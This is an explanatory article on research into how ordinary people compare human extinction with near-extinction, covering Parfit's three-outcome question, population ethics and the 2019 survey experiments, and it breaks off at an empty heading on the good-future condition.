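# How ordinary people judge human extinction compared with near-extinction

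## Parfit's three outcomes and what "uniquely bad" means

Since 2019, psychologists have used experiments and surveys to study how ordinary people judge human extinction, particularly how much worse they think it would be than near-extinction. Extinction here means that all humans die or disappear and no one lives after them. Near-extinction means a catastrophe that kills most people but leaves survivors who might recover. Few people dispute that extinction would be worse, but they disagree about how much worse. The size of that gap matters for policy. If losing the last survivors is a far greater loss than losing everyone else, governments have reason to treat preventing extinction as a separate task from ordinary disaster planning.

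The comparison comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who made it in 1984 at the end of a book about rationality, personal identity and future generations. Parfit thought extinction would be far worse than near-extinction and predicted that most people would disagree. The first test of that prediction came 35 years later and supported it.

### The three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills all of it. He took for granted that the 99% war would be worse than peace and the 100% war worse still, and asked which difference is greater. The first difference is between peace and the 99% war, and the second is between the 99% war and the 100% war. Parfit wrote that most people believe the first difference is greater, but he believed the second to be "very much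 greater".

Parfit's remark about most people was a guess, offered without evidence, and he went on to give his reasons for the opposite answer. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago. Parfit observed that if this possible history were a day, what has happened so far would fill a fraction of a second (five thousand years out of a billion comes to about 0.4 seconds). Nearly all of that history may still lie ahead after a war that 1% of humanity survives, whereas a war that kills everyone would end it.

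Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the total happiness in them, would point to the vast amount of happiness that extinction rules out. Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, held that destroying mankind would be by far the greatest conceivable crime. The other group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness but cares about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world community, and expects the highest achievements in these areas to come in future centuries. Parfit's favourite candidate for future progress was ethics without religion, which he thought many people had studied systematically only since about 1960.

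People can reach Parfit's answer without being utilitarians, but they have to assume that the surviving 1% have a decent chance of rebuilding. Parfit gave no argument for that assumption.

### Deaths now and the lost future

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), which reports the first test, describes the comparison as setting two considerations against each other: the immediate harm, which is the deaths, and the long-term consequence, which is whether humanity keeps its future or loses it permanently. Both considerations rank no catastrophe first and extinction last, so a ranking can't distinguish them and the question has to be about the differences between outcomes. The first difference, between no catastrophe and near-extinction, is greater if only deaths count, because it includes most of them. If the future is the main concern, the second difference,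 between near-extinction and extinction, is greater, because only extinction is certain to end humanity's future.

Schubert and colleagues used the phrase "uniquely bad" for the judgment that the difference between near-extinction and extinction is greater than the difference between no catastrophe and near-extinction. Someone can think extinction is the worst thing that could happen, and want governments to go to great lengths to prevent it, without finding it uniquely bad in this sense. They would hold this view if they gave more weight to the deaths in the near-extinction catastrophe than to everything extinction would add.

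Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, gives a reason to look beyond the deaths when judging extinction. Billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too early, so the main thing extinction changes is whether others outlive them.

Philosophers have also described cases of extinction in which nobody dies early. In Parfit's later paper *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, everyone chooses a treatment that lets them live for a thousand years but makes them infertile, and human history ends when they die. Jonathan Glover imagined a pill that makes every living person as well off as possible but also infertile. Anyone who still feels that something has gone badly wrong in these cases must be responding to the lost future or to something else about the end of humanity.

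Parfit's original wording brings in factors besides the two considerations, so Schubert and colleagues changed it before putting it to the public. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", because peace has pleasant associations, and left the nature of the catastrophe open where Parfit had specified a nuclear war. They also lowered the toll of the middle outcome from 99% to 80%, to make it more believable that the survivors could recover. This last change widens the gap in deaths between the middle outcome and extinction from 1% of the population to 20%.

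### When the future outweighs the deaths

The formula below is an illustration; neither Parfit nor the psychologists presented it to anyone. Let *N* be the number of people alive, and *f* the share of them who die in the near-extinction catastrophe. Let *F* be the number of future lives at stake if no catastrophe happens, and *w* the weight of one future life against one present death. The value of *w* is 1 for someone who cares equally about both and 0 for someone who gives no weight to future lives. Let *q* be the chance that the survivors never recover, in which case near-extinction also deprives humanity of its future.

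Near-extinction then costs *fN* deaths, plus a chance *q* of losing a future worth *wF*. Extinction costs *N* deaths and the whole of *wF*. The two differences follow by subtraction:

First difference = *fN* + *qwF*

Second difference = (1 − *f*)*N* + (1 − *q*)*wF*

Extinction is uniquely bad when the second line exceeds the first, which rearranges to:

**(1 − 2*q*)*wF* > (2*f* − 1)*N***

The right-hand side is the number of deaths in the first step minus the number in the second. With 8 billion people alive and 80% killed, the first step kills 6.4 billion people and the second kills the remaining 1.6 billion, a difference of 4.8 billion. With 99% killed, the figures are 7.92 billion and 80 million, a difference of 7.84 billion. If the survivors are sure to recover (*q* = 0), the value of the future has to outweigh that many present deaths. As recovery becomes less likely, the value required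 rises, slowly at first and then very steeply.

| Chance that survivors never recover (*q*) | *wF* must exceed, if 80% die | *wF* must exceed, if 99% die |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8 billion | 7.84 billion |
| 0.25 | 9.6 billion | 15.68 billion |
| 0.4 | 24 billion | 39.2 billion |
| 0.49 | 240 billion | 392 billion |
| 0.5 or more | no value is enough | no value is enough |

As the bottom row shows, extinction can't be uniquely bad if the survivors are at least as likely to fail as to rebuild, however long or good the future would have been. Near-extinction then already removes at least half of the future's expected value. Going from near-extinction to extinction can't remove more than that, and it involves far fewer deaths. So someone who values the long-term future above everything else, but doubts that the survivors could rebuild, should give the answer that Parfit attributed to most people.

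Such a person may have in mind a case like the one Greaves (2023) describes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, in which a nuclear war or pandemic leaves a much smaller population at subsistence level and advanced technological civilization never re-emerges. Humans survive, but most of what would have made the future large and good is lost. The formula covers this case if we read *q* as the expected share of the future's value that near-extinction destroys.

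Switching from 99% to 80% lowered the excess of deaths, and presumably lowered *q* as well, since 1.6 billion survivors are better placed than 80 million. Both changes favour the judgment that extinction is uniquely bad. By this arithmetic, anyone who rejects that judgment at 80% should also reject it at 99%, so the psychologists gave Parfit's prediction a harder test than his own wording would have.

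The formula also shows that a single answer reveals little about a person's reasons. Someone who picks the first difference may hold the moral view that future people have no weight. They may also be relying on a forecast, either because they expect few future people or because they doubt that the survivors would recover.

### How many future lives

*F* is usually taken to be 10¹⁶, or ten thousand trillion, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in 2013 as a conservative estimate of the future human lives at stake. Thorstad (2023) explains the calculation in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. A billion people living on Earth at any one time, for a billion years, gives 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Bostrom called this conservative because it leaves out settlements in space and minds that run on computers.

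With Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives and certain recovery, the present deaths barely affect the result. If 80% of people are killed, extinction is uniquely bad unless one present death counts as much as about two million future lives. If 99% are killed, the threshold is about 1.3 million. Anyone who accepts Bostrom's figure, expects the survivors to recover and gives future people more than a tiny weight has to agree with Parfit.

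Thorstad doesn't accept the number, and thinks that humanity will probably die out long before a billion years have passed. Standard population models also give a real chance that the population will fall well below a billion. The first point alone can change the result. Thorstad uses a 20% risk of extinction per century as a pessimistic figure, which is close to what several writers estimate for the present century. If that risk stays constant, humanity can expect to complete only four more centuries. With Bostrom's population of a billion, that makes 4 billion future lives, fewer than the 4.8 billion that the 80% version requires, so extinction isn't uniquely bad even if future lives count in full. At a constant 1% per century, the expectation is 99 centuries and 99 billion lives, and a future life needs only about a twentieth of the weight of a present death for extinction to be uniquely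 bad.

These results are sensitive to population. With ten billion people, the 20% risk would give 40 billion lives, well above the threshold. The results also assume that the risk never falls. Defenders of large estimates often assume instead that risk is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level, and much of the case for an astronomical *F* depends on that assumption. Respondents in an experiment have their own beliefs about population and future risk, however vague, and they rely on them unless the question supplies others.

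### Whether lives that never begin can count as a loss

The weight *w* is a question for population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The total view ranks outcomes by the sum of welfare in all the lives ever lived. On this view, *w* is around 1 for future lives about as good as present ones. It is perhaps a little higher, because a death now removes only the rest of a life, whereas preventing a life from beginning removes all of it. Greaves notes that the total view quite naturally implies that early extinction would be enormously bad, and that the implications of person-affecting views are much less clear.

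A person-affecting view holds that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone who exists or will exist. Narveson gave the idea its best-known form in a 1967 paper, arguing that utilitarianism commits us to making people happy but not to creating happy people. If humanity dies out, the people who would have come later never exist, so on this view their absence is bad for nobody, and *w* is 0. In the 80% version, the comparison is then 6.4 billion deaths against 1.6 billion, and extinction is not uniquely bad.

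Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, argues against Jeff McMahan, who regards extinction as the worst of all practically possible outcomes. Roberts accepts that people who might have existed matter for their own sakes, and that a happy life benefits the person who has it. But in this account, a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists at some time in that outcome. Someone hit by a car has suffered a loss that counts, and so has a child whose parents bring it into an avoidably burdened life, but a person who never exists has not. Other things equal, and with some restrictions, humanity's dying out therefore makes the world neither better nor worse. This does not justify killing anyone, since the deaths of 8 billion people would be 8 billion losses that count.

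Parfit had rejected person-affecting principles in the same book because of what he called the non-identity problem. Suppose a community adopts a risky energy policy that may cause a catastrophe centuries later. The policy also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so the victims would never have existed without it. If their lives are still worth living, the policy was not worse for any of them. Parfit thought there must still be a moral objection to it, and concluded that the right principle concerns the quality and quantity of the lives people live rather than what is good or bad for particular individuals. He admitted that he had failed to find that principle, so his verdict on extinction rests on a conviction about cases rather than a complete theory.

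No theory has since won general acceptance. Greaves, in *Population axiology*, reports that every existing theory, including person-affecting ones, faces objections that at least seem serious at first sight, because, as several proofs show, no theory can satisfy all the conditions that seem compelling. Thornley, in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, argues against every possible person-affecting view and suggests, as one practical implication, that governments should do more to reduce the risk of extinction this century.

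Treating extra good lives as neutral can also cancel out other gains and losses, which simply adding zero value would not do. Mogensen gives an example. In outcome A one person lives at welfare level 5. In outcome B that person is at level 6 and a second person exists at level 1. In outcome C the same two people are both at level 5. C is better than B, since the same people have more welfare in total, shared equally. But C can't be better than A, because it differs from A only by an extra good life, which is supposed to be neutral. So B can't be better than A either, even though it makes the first person better off and adds only a neutral life. The philosopher John Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy". If neutrality is greedy, someone who is neutral about future lives but prizes art and science may be unable to say that humanity's survival would be better, since the extra lives could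 cancel out the value of the art and science. The extra good lives can also cancel out the misery of the bad ones, which is why Mogensen denies that neutrality about good lives makes extinction desirable.

Some people would make *w* negative because they expect future lives to contain more misery than happiness. Parfit never claimed to be certain that the future would be good. In a 2011 book that Mogensen quotes, he said only that our descendants *might* make the future very good.

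### What surveys asked before 2019

Surveys asked about extinction well before anyone tested Parfit's prediction, but they asked people to forecast whether and when it would happen and how likely it was. Tonn, Hemrick and Conrad (2006), in *Cognitive representations of the future*, reported a web survey of 572 people in 24 countries, about 45% of whom believed that humankind would become extinct. Tonn's later paper *Beliefs about Human Extinction* (2009) gives the same percentage for "almost 600" respondents, probably the same ones, and adds that many of those who expected extinction thought it could happen within 500 to 1,000 years. The 2006 respondents thought about the future on a much shorter scale than Parfit's billion years. When they heard the word "future", they thought a median of 10 years ahead, and they could imagine it only up to around 15 to 20 years ahead.

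In *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses*, Randle and Eckersley (2015) asked 2,073 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia in early 2013 how likely it was that "our existing way of life will end" in the next 100 years, and how likely it was that humans "will be wiped out" in the same period. Of the respondents, 54% put the chance of the first at 50% or more, and 24% put the chance of the second that high. The questions come close to distinguishing a collapse with survivors from extinction, but Randle and Eckersley didn't ask how bad either would be.

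People's estimates of the chance of extinction are unstable. For *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, an intern at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, surveyed 395 Americans online in July 2018 and had them type in a percentage instead of choosing from a scale. Their median estimates were 1% within 50 years, 5% within 100 and 20% within 500. Only 13% put the 100-year chance at 50% or more, about half the share that Randle and Eckersley had found. The same write-up describes surveys that Spencer Greenberg ran in 2017, in which two samples of more than 200 people answered an identically worded question with medians of 1% and 0.00001%. Unfamiliarity may explain some of this instability, since 49 of the 395 volunteered that they rarely or never thought about extinction.

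That survey did include one question about priorities. On a scale from 0 to 10, the median respondent rated the government's current effort to prevent extinction at 2.5 and the effort it should make at 6.2. People evidently wanted more done, but the question didn't involve comparing extinction with a catastrophe that left survivors. Schubert wrote in a blog post, also titled *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, that writers had often cited and discussed Parfit's prediction but nobody had tested it before the 2019 study.

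## The 2019 surveys: most people did not judge extinction uniquely bad

Before testing Parfit's prediction, Schubert and colleagues asked whether people think human extinction would be bad at all. In Study 1, 143 of 183 Americans (78%) said it would be bad when asked to choose between "bad" and "not bad". On a scale from 1 (definitely not bad) to 7 (definitely bad), the average answer was 5.61.

Answers varied widely around that average. The standard deviation, a measure of this spread, was 2.11, compared with 2 if equal numbers of people had chosen each of the seven points. With such a high average, a spread this wide means that some people answered near the bottom of the scale, which fits the 22% who chose "not bad".

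Fewer people appear to call extinction bad when they have a middle option. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) offered "good", "bad" and "neither". Across two American samples and one Chinese sample, 66% to 70% chose "bad", 21% to 27% chose "neither" and only 7% to 9% chose "good". Some of the 78% who chose "bad" in 2019 may therefore have been close to neutral and picked it as the closer of two answers.

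The participants in Study 1 also wanted extinction prevented. On seven-point scales with 4 as the midpoint, they averaged 6.01 for how strongly they felt that extinction needs to be prevented and 5.69 for whether they had a moral obligation to prevent it. They averaged 5.43 when asked whether work to prevent extinction deserved money more than other things governments pay for, such as education, health care and social security.

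Taken literally, the funding answer puts preventing extinction ahead of schools and hospitals, which is hard to reconcile with later evidence. In 2024 Coleman and colleagues asked 251 Americans to rank eight issues by importance. Reducing the risk of extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order, and ahead of only transportation and car crashes. The 2019 question grouped the other issues together in a questionnaire about extinction, whereas in the 2024 ranking people had to compare extinction with each issue by name. The 2019 rating is good evidence that people take extinction seriously, but weak evidence about how they would divide a budget.

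Expectations about the future may partly explain why people find extinction bad. In Study 1, participants rated how good the future would be if humanity survived, and on average they expected it to be roughly as good as the present (4.48, where 4 meant "about as good"). The better they expected it to be, the worse they judged extinction. The correlation was 0.51, so these expectations statistically account for about a quarter of the variation in how bad people found extinction. Judgments of badness correlated less strongly with general optimism (0.32) and with the belief that the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence (0.22).

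That last question is close to the question of whether future lives have any positive weight. So in this sample, people's forecasts for humanity predicted how they judged extinction better than their views about the value of extra lives did. But one abstract question is a crude measure of population ethics, and a crude measure tends to produce a weak correlation. The stronger correlation also doesn't show that hope for the future makes extinction seem worse. Someone who thinks badly of humanity might both expect a poor future and find extinction less bad.

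### The two-step question

None of these questions tested Parfit's prediction, because none asked participants to compare extinction with a catastrophe that leaves survivors. Study 2 added that comparison. Participants in the control condition, who were given no added information about the future, first ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, near-extinction (80% of people killed) and extinction.

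Only people who ranked no catastrophe first and extinction last were then shown the outcomes again on a new page and asked, "In terms of badness, which difference is greater": the one between no catastrophe and near-extinction, or the one between near-extinction and extinction?

The filter is needed because someone who thinks extinction would be better than near-extinction sees going from 80% dead to 100% dead as an improvement, so it makes no sense to ask them how much worse it is.

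Like the lower death toll, replacing Parfit's "peace" with "no catastrophe" and dropping "nuclear war" probably made it easier to judge extinction uniquely bad. "Peace" has pleasant associations and would have widened the first difference, because it describes a better world than ours, which has wars, whereas "no catastrophe" only means that things carry on. In *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, a conference talk about the experiments, Schubert (2018) said that the team dropped "nuclear war" because it had no specific interest in that cause. A nuclear war also raises the question of blame, and may suggest a poisoned world in which survivors would struggle to rebuild.

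Participants in the control condition were not told whether the survivors would recover, so they had to predict this themselves. Anyone who doubted recovery had good reason to choose the first difference.

### What people answered

Schubert and colleagues surveyed British adults, American adults and students at the University of Oxford, and preregistered the British and American studies. In all three samples, most people who reached the second step said the difference between no catastrophe and near-extinction was greater. The share who judged extinction uniquely bad was 23% in Britain (50 of 213), 19% in the United States (27 of 144) and 37% among the students (24 of 65).

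The table also includes a fourth group, people who regard reducing existential risk as the most important cause. The last column recalculates each share to include everyone in the control condition, and counts those who gave another ranking as not judging extinction uniquely bad.

| Sample | In the control condition | Gave the expected ranking | Judged extinction uniquely bad | Share of those with the expected ranking | Share of everyone |
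|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British adults | 257 | 213 | 50 | 23% | 19% |
| American adults | 164 | 144 | 27 | 19% | 16% |
| Oxford students | 99 | 65 | 24 | 37% | 24% |
| Existential risk reducers | 31 | 28 | 24 | 86% | 77% |

The main result holds after allowing for sampling error. Among respondents with the expected ranking, the 95% confidence interval for the share who judged extinction uniquely bad runs from about 18% to 30% in the British sample and from about 13% to 26% in the American sample. These intervals overlap heavily, so the surveys provide no evidence that the countries differ. The students' interval is wider, from about 26% to 49%, and only just excludes an even split.

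Parfit's guess about most people was right for these samples. Everyone who answered the second question had just ranked extinction as the worst of the three outcomes, so the majority weren't indifferent to it. But they rejected the claim that losing the last fifth of humanity, and the future with it, would be worse than losing the first four fifths.

### People committed to reducing existential risk

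An abstract question about differences between hypothetical catastrophes might not measure anything people care about. To check, Schubert and colleagues gave it to people devoted to reducing existential risks, which are risks of extinction or of some other disaster that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential. If the question works, their answers should differ from other people's, because they should judge extinction uniquely bad without any prompting.

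The team recruited 196 people through the Effective Altruism Newsletter and social media groups about existential risk. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and some of its members consider existential risk the most important problem. The team kept only the 83 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause, then removed 12 who failed an attention check. That left 71 people, of whom 31 saw the control version and 40 saw a version in which the future would be very good. In the control condition, 28 gave the expected ranking, and 24 of those (86%) judged extinction uniquely bad.

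Only 28 risk reducers took part, but the gap between 86% and 23% is too large for sample size to matter much. The lower end of their 95% interval is about 68%, far above the upper end for any other sample. So the question separates people who accept the case for giving extinction special priority from people who have mostly never considered it. If participants had found the question meaningless and answered at random, both groups would have split roughly in half.

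Schubert and colleagues suggest that judging extinction uniquely bad "may be a key motivator" for devoting oneself to preventing it, but the comparison can't establish this. Many of these people had probably met Parfit's three outcomes before, since writers on existential risk often cite them, and may have known which answer their community favours. They may have joined that community because they already held the judgment, or picked it up after joining. They also differed from the public in other ways, with an average age of about 31 and only 14% women. The team selected them by the cause they named, not by anything they had done, so the link to real-world behaviour rests on how they described their own priorities.

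The four dissenters put existential risk first among causes but still thought the first difference was greater. These views are consistent, since someone who thinks an extinction catastrophe is fairly likely could want to prevent it above all else simply because it would kill 8 billion people.

### The people who failed the ranking

The published percentages leave out everyone who gave a different ranking: 44 people in the British control condition (17%), 20 in the American one, and 34 of the Oxford students (just over a third). The talk put their share at 10%. When asked about such people after the talk, Schubert said that online surveys always produce some responses that are hard to understand, and advised against reading much into them.

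Three outcomes can be ranked in six orders, five of which counted as failing. The article reports how many people failed, but not which orders they chose. Some may have ranked near-extinction as worst because it leaves survivors to grieve and go hungry, while extinction leaves nobody to suffer. Others may have ranked extinction as best because of what humans do to animals and the planet, or because they think life contains more misery than happiness. The 7% to 9% of people who told Coleman and colleagues that extinction would be good give a rough idea of how many might rank it as best. A few may think the world so overcrowded that near-extinction would be an improvement. Some presumably misread the instructions and listed the outcomes from worst to best.

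Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the students' answers. In the version with a very good future, 15 of 97 students failed the ranking, compared with 34 of 99 in the control condition. Careless students should have been about equally common in both groups, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. Some students in the control condition probably ranked the outcomes differently because of how they imagined life with or without the catastrophe, which mattered less when the text described a very good future. The longer text may also have been harder to misread.

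How to count these people depends on why they failed. Someone who sincerely thinks extinction is better than near-extinction rejects the idea that extinction is uniquely bad more firmly than someone who chose the first difference, and so belongs in the total. People who misread the instructions might have chosen either difference. Including everyone who failed lowers the shares to 19%, 16% and 24%.

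The most generous assumption for Parfit's view is that everyone who did not rank the outcomes in the expected order would have judged extinction uniquely bad. The shares would then be 37% in Britain and 29% in the United States, still a minority in both. Among the students the share would be 59%, but a majority would require at least 26 of the 34 who chose another order to judge extinction uniquely bad, which is hard to believe given the reasons people have for choosing another order.

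The filter does affect the comparison between students and the public. Among people who passed it, 37% of students judged extinction uniquely bad, compared with 23% and 19% in the public samples. When everyone is included, the gaps shrink to about five and eight percentage points, which chance could easily produce in samples of this size. The data are therefore weak evidence that Oxford students see extinction differently from everyone else.

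### What a choice between two differences can't measure

The second step shows which difference each person thinks is greater, but not by how much. A person who counts only deaths will think the difference between near-extinction and extinction is a quarter as large as the first difference, because a quarter as many people die. Another person may give the lost future a lot of weight and think the second difference is nine tenths as large as the first. These two people disagree substantially, but both would answer that the first difference is greater.

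Parfit thought the second difference "very much greater", but some of the 23% in Britain who judged it greater may have thought it only slightly so. The 23% is therefore best read as an upper limit on how many of those who passed the ranking shared Parfit's view.

Accounts of the study sometimes miss this distinction. In *We're not great at thinking about the long-term consequences of catastrophes*, an article for the British Psychological Society, Warren (2019) concluded that people tend to see extinction as "a far worse outcome than any other" only when forced to think beyond the short term. But the task did not measure how much worse participants considered extinction than the other outcomes. Participants who considered extinction far worse than near-extinction would still count as not finding it uniquely bad if they saw an even greater difference between near-extinction and no catastrophe.

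Participants had to pick one difference even if they thought the two were equal or had no idea. Guessing pulls a result towards 50%, so it can't have created the majority and may have made it look smaller than it was. If one in ten British participants had guessed, the share of the others who judged extinction uniquely bad would have been about 21% instead of 23%.

A more worrying possibility is that some people did a subtraction instead of making a moral judgment. If they took "difference" arithmetically, the gap between 0 and 80 percent is larger than the gap between 80 and 100. Asking about "badness" makes this reading less likely but doesn't rule it out. Subtraction can't be the whole explanation, because significantly more people judged extinction uniquely bad when the same percentages applied to zebras. But letting people rate each outcome's badness on an open-ended scale would have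 avoided the problem and measured the size of both differences.

Schubert and colleagues also tried another measure with the risk reducers. They compared painless extinction with a catastrophe that kills half the world's population, after which humanity recovers and lives on for a very long time. Participants used seven-point scales to indicate which outcome they would rather prevent, which of two political parties they would support if each worked to prevent one of the outcomes, and which risk government leaders ought to reduce. These questions improve on the main task because people can express degrees of preference and recovery is certain.

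But these questions don't isolate concern about the lost future. Painless extinction still ends 8 billion lives, twice as many as the other catastrophe, so a person who cares only about deaths also has a reason to prevent it. Only someone who minds suffering much more than death would clearly favour preventing the catastrophe with survivors. The article describes the questions but gives the answers only in its supplementary materials. It does the same with five further studies, reporting only that they supported the main findings.

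### Who took part

The British participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Schubert said in the talk that the team typically recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, a similar service run by Amazon. People who sign up to such sites are not a random selection of the public, though the article describes both groups as samples of the general public. The average age was about 37 in both countries, and only 35% of the British participants were women.

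The imbalance between the sexes in the British sample can't be why most participants did not judge extinction uniquely bad. Suppose the control condition had the same mix and all 50 people who judged extinction uniquely bad were women. Then about two thirds of the women who passed the ranking, and none of the men, would have held that view. In a population with equal numbers of men and women, the overall share would be about a third.

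Age, education and willingness to do online surveys are harder to correct for because they could distort the results by any amount, but the distortion would have to be very large to reverse the finding. If half of British adults resembled the participants, 23% of whom judged extinction uniquely bad, about 77% of the other half would have to judge it uniquely bad to produce an even split. The direction of the finding is more reliable than the exact percentages, and neither necessarily holds outside the two rich English-speaking countries surveyed.

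Schubert and colleagues list among their funders the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Centre for Effective Altruism, which both have an interest in the subject. Neither had an obvious reason to hope the public would reject the idea that extinction is uniquely bad. The team published its data and materials so that others could check the analysis.

Most participants were giving a first reaction. In a blog post about the study, Schubert noted that questions about extinction are intrinsically difficult and that most people haven't thought much about them. A perfectly representative sample would have given a more precise estimate of the public's first reactions, but it would not have made it any clearer how firmly people hold to their answers.

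## What changed people's answers in the 2019 experiments

Schubert and colleagues suspected two reasons why so few people in the control condition judged extinction uniquely bad. People might feel so strongly for the victims that they think mainly about the deaths, or they might not think about the long-term future. To test these ideas, the team wrote four altered versions of the question. One replaced the human victims with zebras, and another made people infertile instead of killing them. The other two kept the human deaths, but one added a reminder to consider the future and the other added a description of a very good future.

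The team predicted that all four versions would raise the share of people who judged extinction uniquely bad. Each participant saw one randomly assigned version, then went through the same two steps as in the control condition. About 250 people saw each version in Britain and about 170 in the United States. In the table, the first two columns of figures cover people who gave the expected ranking, and the last two cover everyone who saw that version.

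| Version | Britain | United States | Britain, everyone | United States, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% (50 of 213) | 19% (27 of 144) | 19% | 16% |
| Zebras | 44% (98 of 221) | 35% (55 of 159) | 40% | 32% |
| Sterilization | 47% (97 of 208) | 29% (44 of 153) | 38% | 26% |
| Reminder | 50% (97 of 193) | 39% (58 of 147) | 39% | 33% |
| Good future | 77% (165 of 215) | 67% (105 of 157) | 67% | 60% |

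The last two columns matter because people read their version before they reached the ranking filter. In Britain, 90% of those who read about zebras passed the filter, compared with 78% of those who read the reminder. The versions may have affected who reached the comparison as well as how they answered it. Counting everyone avoids this problem and lowers all the figures, but the pattern stays much the same. Every version had a higher figure than the control, and only the good-future version produced a majority.

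### Zebras instead of people

The zebra version copied the control wording, except that the catastrophe killed 80% or 100% of the world's zebras. The team picked zebras because their extinction, unlike that of pigs or dogs, would probably have little effect on humans. In the 2018 talk, Schubert said that people probably feel less for an individual zebra than for an individual human, but may still care quite strongly about the species. If sympathy for the victims explained the control answers, more people should judge zebra extinction uniquely bad than human extinction. In Britain, 44% judged zebra extinction uniquely bad, compared with 23% for human extinction in the control group. In the United States, the figures were 35% and 19%.

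Replacing humans with zebras also removes people's personal stake in the outcome, though, so sympathy isn't the only thing that changes. Someone who imagines a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity will probably imagine dying in it, or losing most of the people they love. Extinction would raise their own chance of death from 80% to 100%, a much smaller step than the one from safety to 80%. Fear for themselves and their family, like sympathy for strangers, therefore makes the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dying seem greater than the difference between 80% dying and extinction.

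It is also easier to picture zebras recovering, because the survivors only have to breed, whereas surviving humans would have to rebuild farming, medicine and government as well. Doubts about recovery are therefore a reason to judge the first difference greater for humans, but not for zebras.

Many people didn't change their answer. Even when the question was about zebras, 56% of the British participants and 65% of the Americans thought losing the first four fifths of the population made a greater difference than losing the last fifth. Most of them probably weren't grieving for individual zebras. Some may have simply subtracted the percentages. Others may think that most of the harm is done once most of a population is gone, whatever the species. Sympathy for human victims can explain only part of the default answer, since most people gave the same answer about zebras.

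### Sterilization instead of death

In the sterilization version, the catastrophe killed nobody but immediately left 80% or 100% of the world's population unable to have children. In the 100% case, humanity would still die out, but only once the people already alive had lived out their lives. Schubert and colleagues expected participants to focus less on the immediate harm if it was infertility rather than death.

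In Britain, 47% judged extinction uniquely bad, twice the share in the control group. In the United States, 29% did, ten percentage points more than in the control group, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). If the change in wording had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear about 6% of the time, and the conventional cutoff for significance is 5%.

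Whether the American result is statistically significant depends on minor choices in the analysis. The published p-value includes Yates's correction, which makes the test more cautious. Without the correction, the same counts give a p-value of about 0.043. With the correction but including people who failed the ranking, it is about 0.040. The American sample is therefore weak evidence for an effect, and should not be read as evidence that sterilization made no difference there. Averaging the British and American results, with more weight on the more precise one, gives an increase of about 17 points.

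The British increase is large, but smaller than one might expect. If people in the control condition were weighing present deaths against future lives, even a modest concern for the future should be enough to make extinction seem uniquely bad once nobody dies. Recovery is also far more believable after a catastrophe that sterilizes 80% of people, because the rest can have children in a world whose farms, hospitals and universities still work. Despite both changes, 53% of the British participants and 71% of the Americans chose the first difference.

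The harm of infertility itself may partly explain this. Many people want children more than almost anything else, and the first step sterilizes four times as many people as the second. Participants also had to work out that universal sterility means extinction, because the text didn't mention it, and some may have trusted doctors to find a cure.

Another feature of this version could instead have raised the share of people who chose the second difference. If nobody can have children, the last generation will grow old with no younger people to grow its food or nurse it. Someone who worried only about those people, and not about the generations that never come, would have reason to choose the second difference. So we can't read the 47% as the share of people who care about humanity's future when nobody is killed.

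Later evidence supports the idea that people have violent deaths in mind when they think about extinction. Coleman and colleagues found that most participants assumed extinction would come through a catastrophe that caused great suffering and killed everyone alive. Participants considered painful extinction worse than painless extinction, but on average they thought extinction was bad whether or not anyone suffered.

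### A reminder of the long term

In the reminder condition (the "salience condition" in the 2019 article), the researchers kept the same three outcomes as in the control but added a short paragraph asking participants to remember the long-term consequences for humanity. They explained that humanity could have a long future if it survived, even after a catastrophe that killed many people, because it could recover, but that there would be no future if everyone died.

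Schubert and colleagues tested whether people neglect the long-term consequences of extinction by reminding some participants to consider them. A reminder might well change the answers of people who had never thought about the future, but people who had already decided that it matters less than the deaths would have little reason to change theirs. With the reminder, the share who judged extinction uniquely bad rose to 50% in Britain and 39% in the United States, significantly above the control group in both countries.

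Even so, the reminder didn't produce a clear majority in either country. The British participants split 97 to 96. Among the Americans, the 95% confidence interval for the share choosing the second difference is about 32% to 48%, so most people like those in the sample would probably still choose the first difference after reading the reminder.

In the talk, Schubert said that the reminder added no real information and only highlighted inferences that people could have made in the control condition. That is true of the sentence about extinction, which spells out what it means for everyone to die, but less clearly true of the sentence about recovery. A participant who had assumed that the remaining fifth of humanity would starve or never rebuild would learn from it that the researchers think recovery is possible.

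Such a participant could change their answer without giving the future any more thought or moral weight than before. Suppose they initially put the chance that the survivors never recover at 60%. They should then choose the first difference, however much they value the future. If the reminder lowers their estimate to 30%, they may choose the second difference without any change in their values. The rise from 23% to 50% in Britain may therefore reflect both greater attention to the future and greater confidence that the survivors would recover. Leaving recovery out of the reminder, or asking people how likely they thought it was, would have helped separate the two.

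The wording was also cautious, describing recovery as possible and stating that humanity "could" go on to a long future. Participants who still doubted that survivors would rebuild, or who expected the future to be short or unpleasant, had no reason to change their answer. Those who stuck with the first difference may have read the reminder carefully and found that it didn't settle the question.

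A longer argument might change more people's answers. Schubert mentioned informal studies in which someone else made a more detailed case for the long-term future, with ethical arguments as well as facts, and recalled a fairly strong effect but gave no figures.

### A very good future

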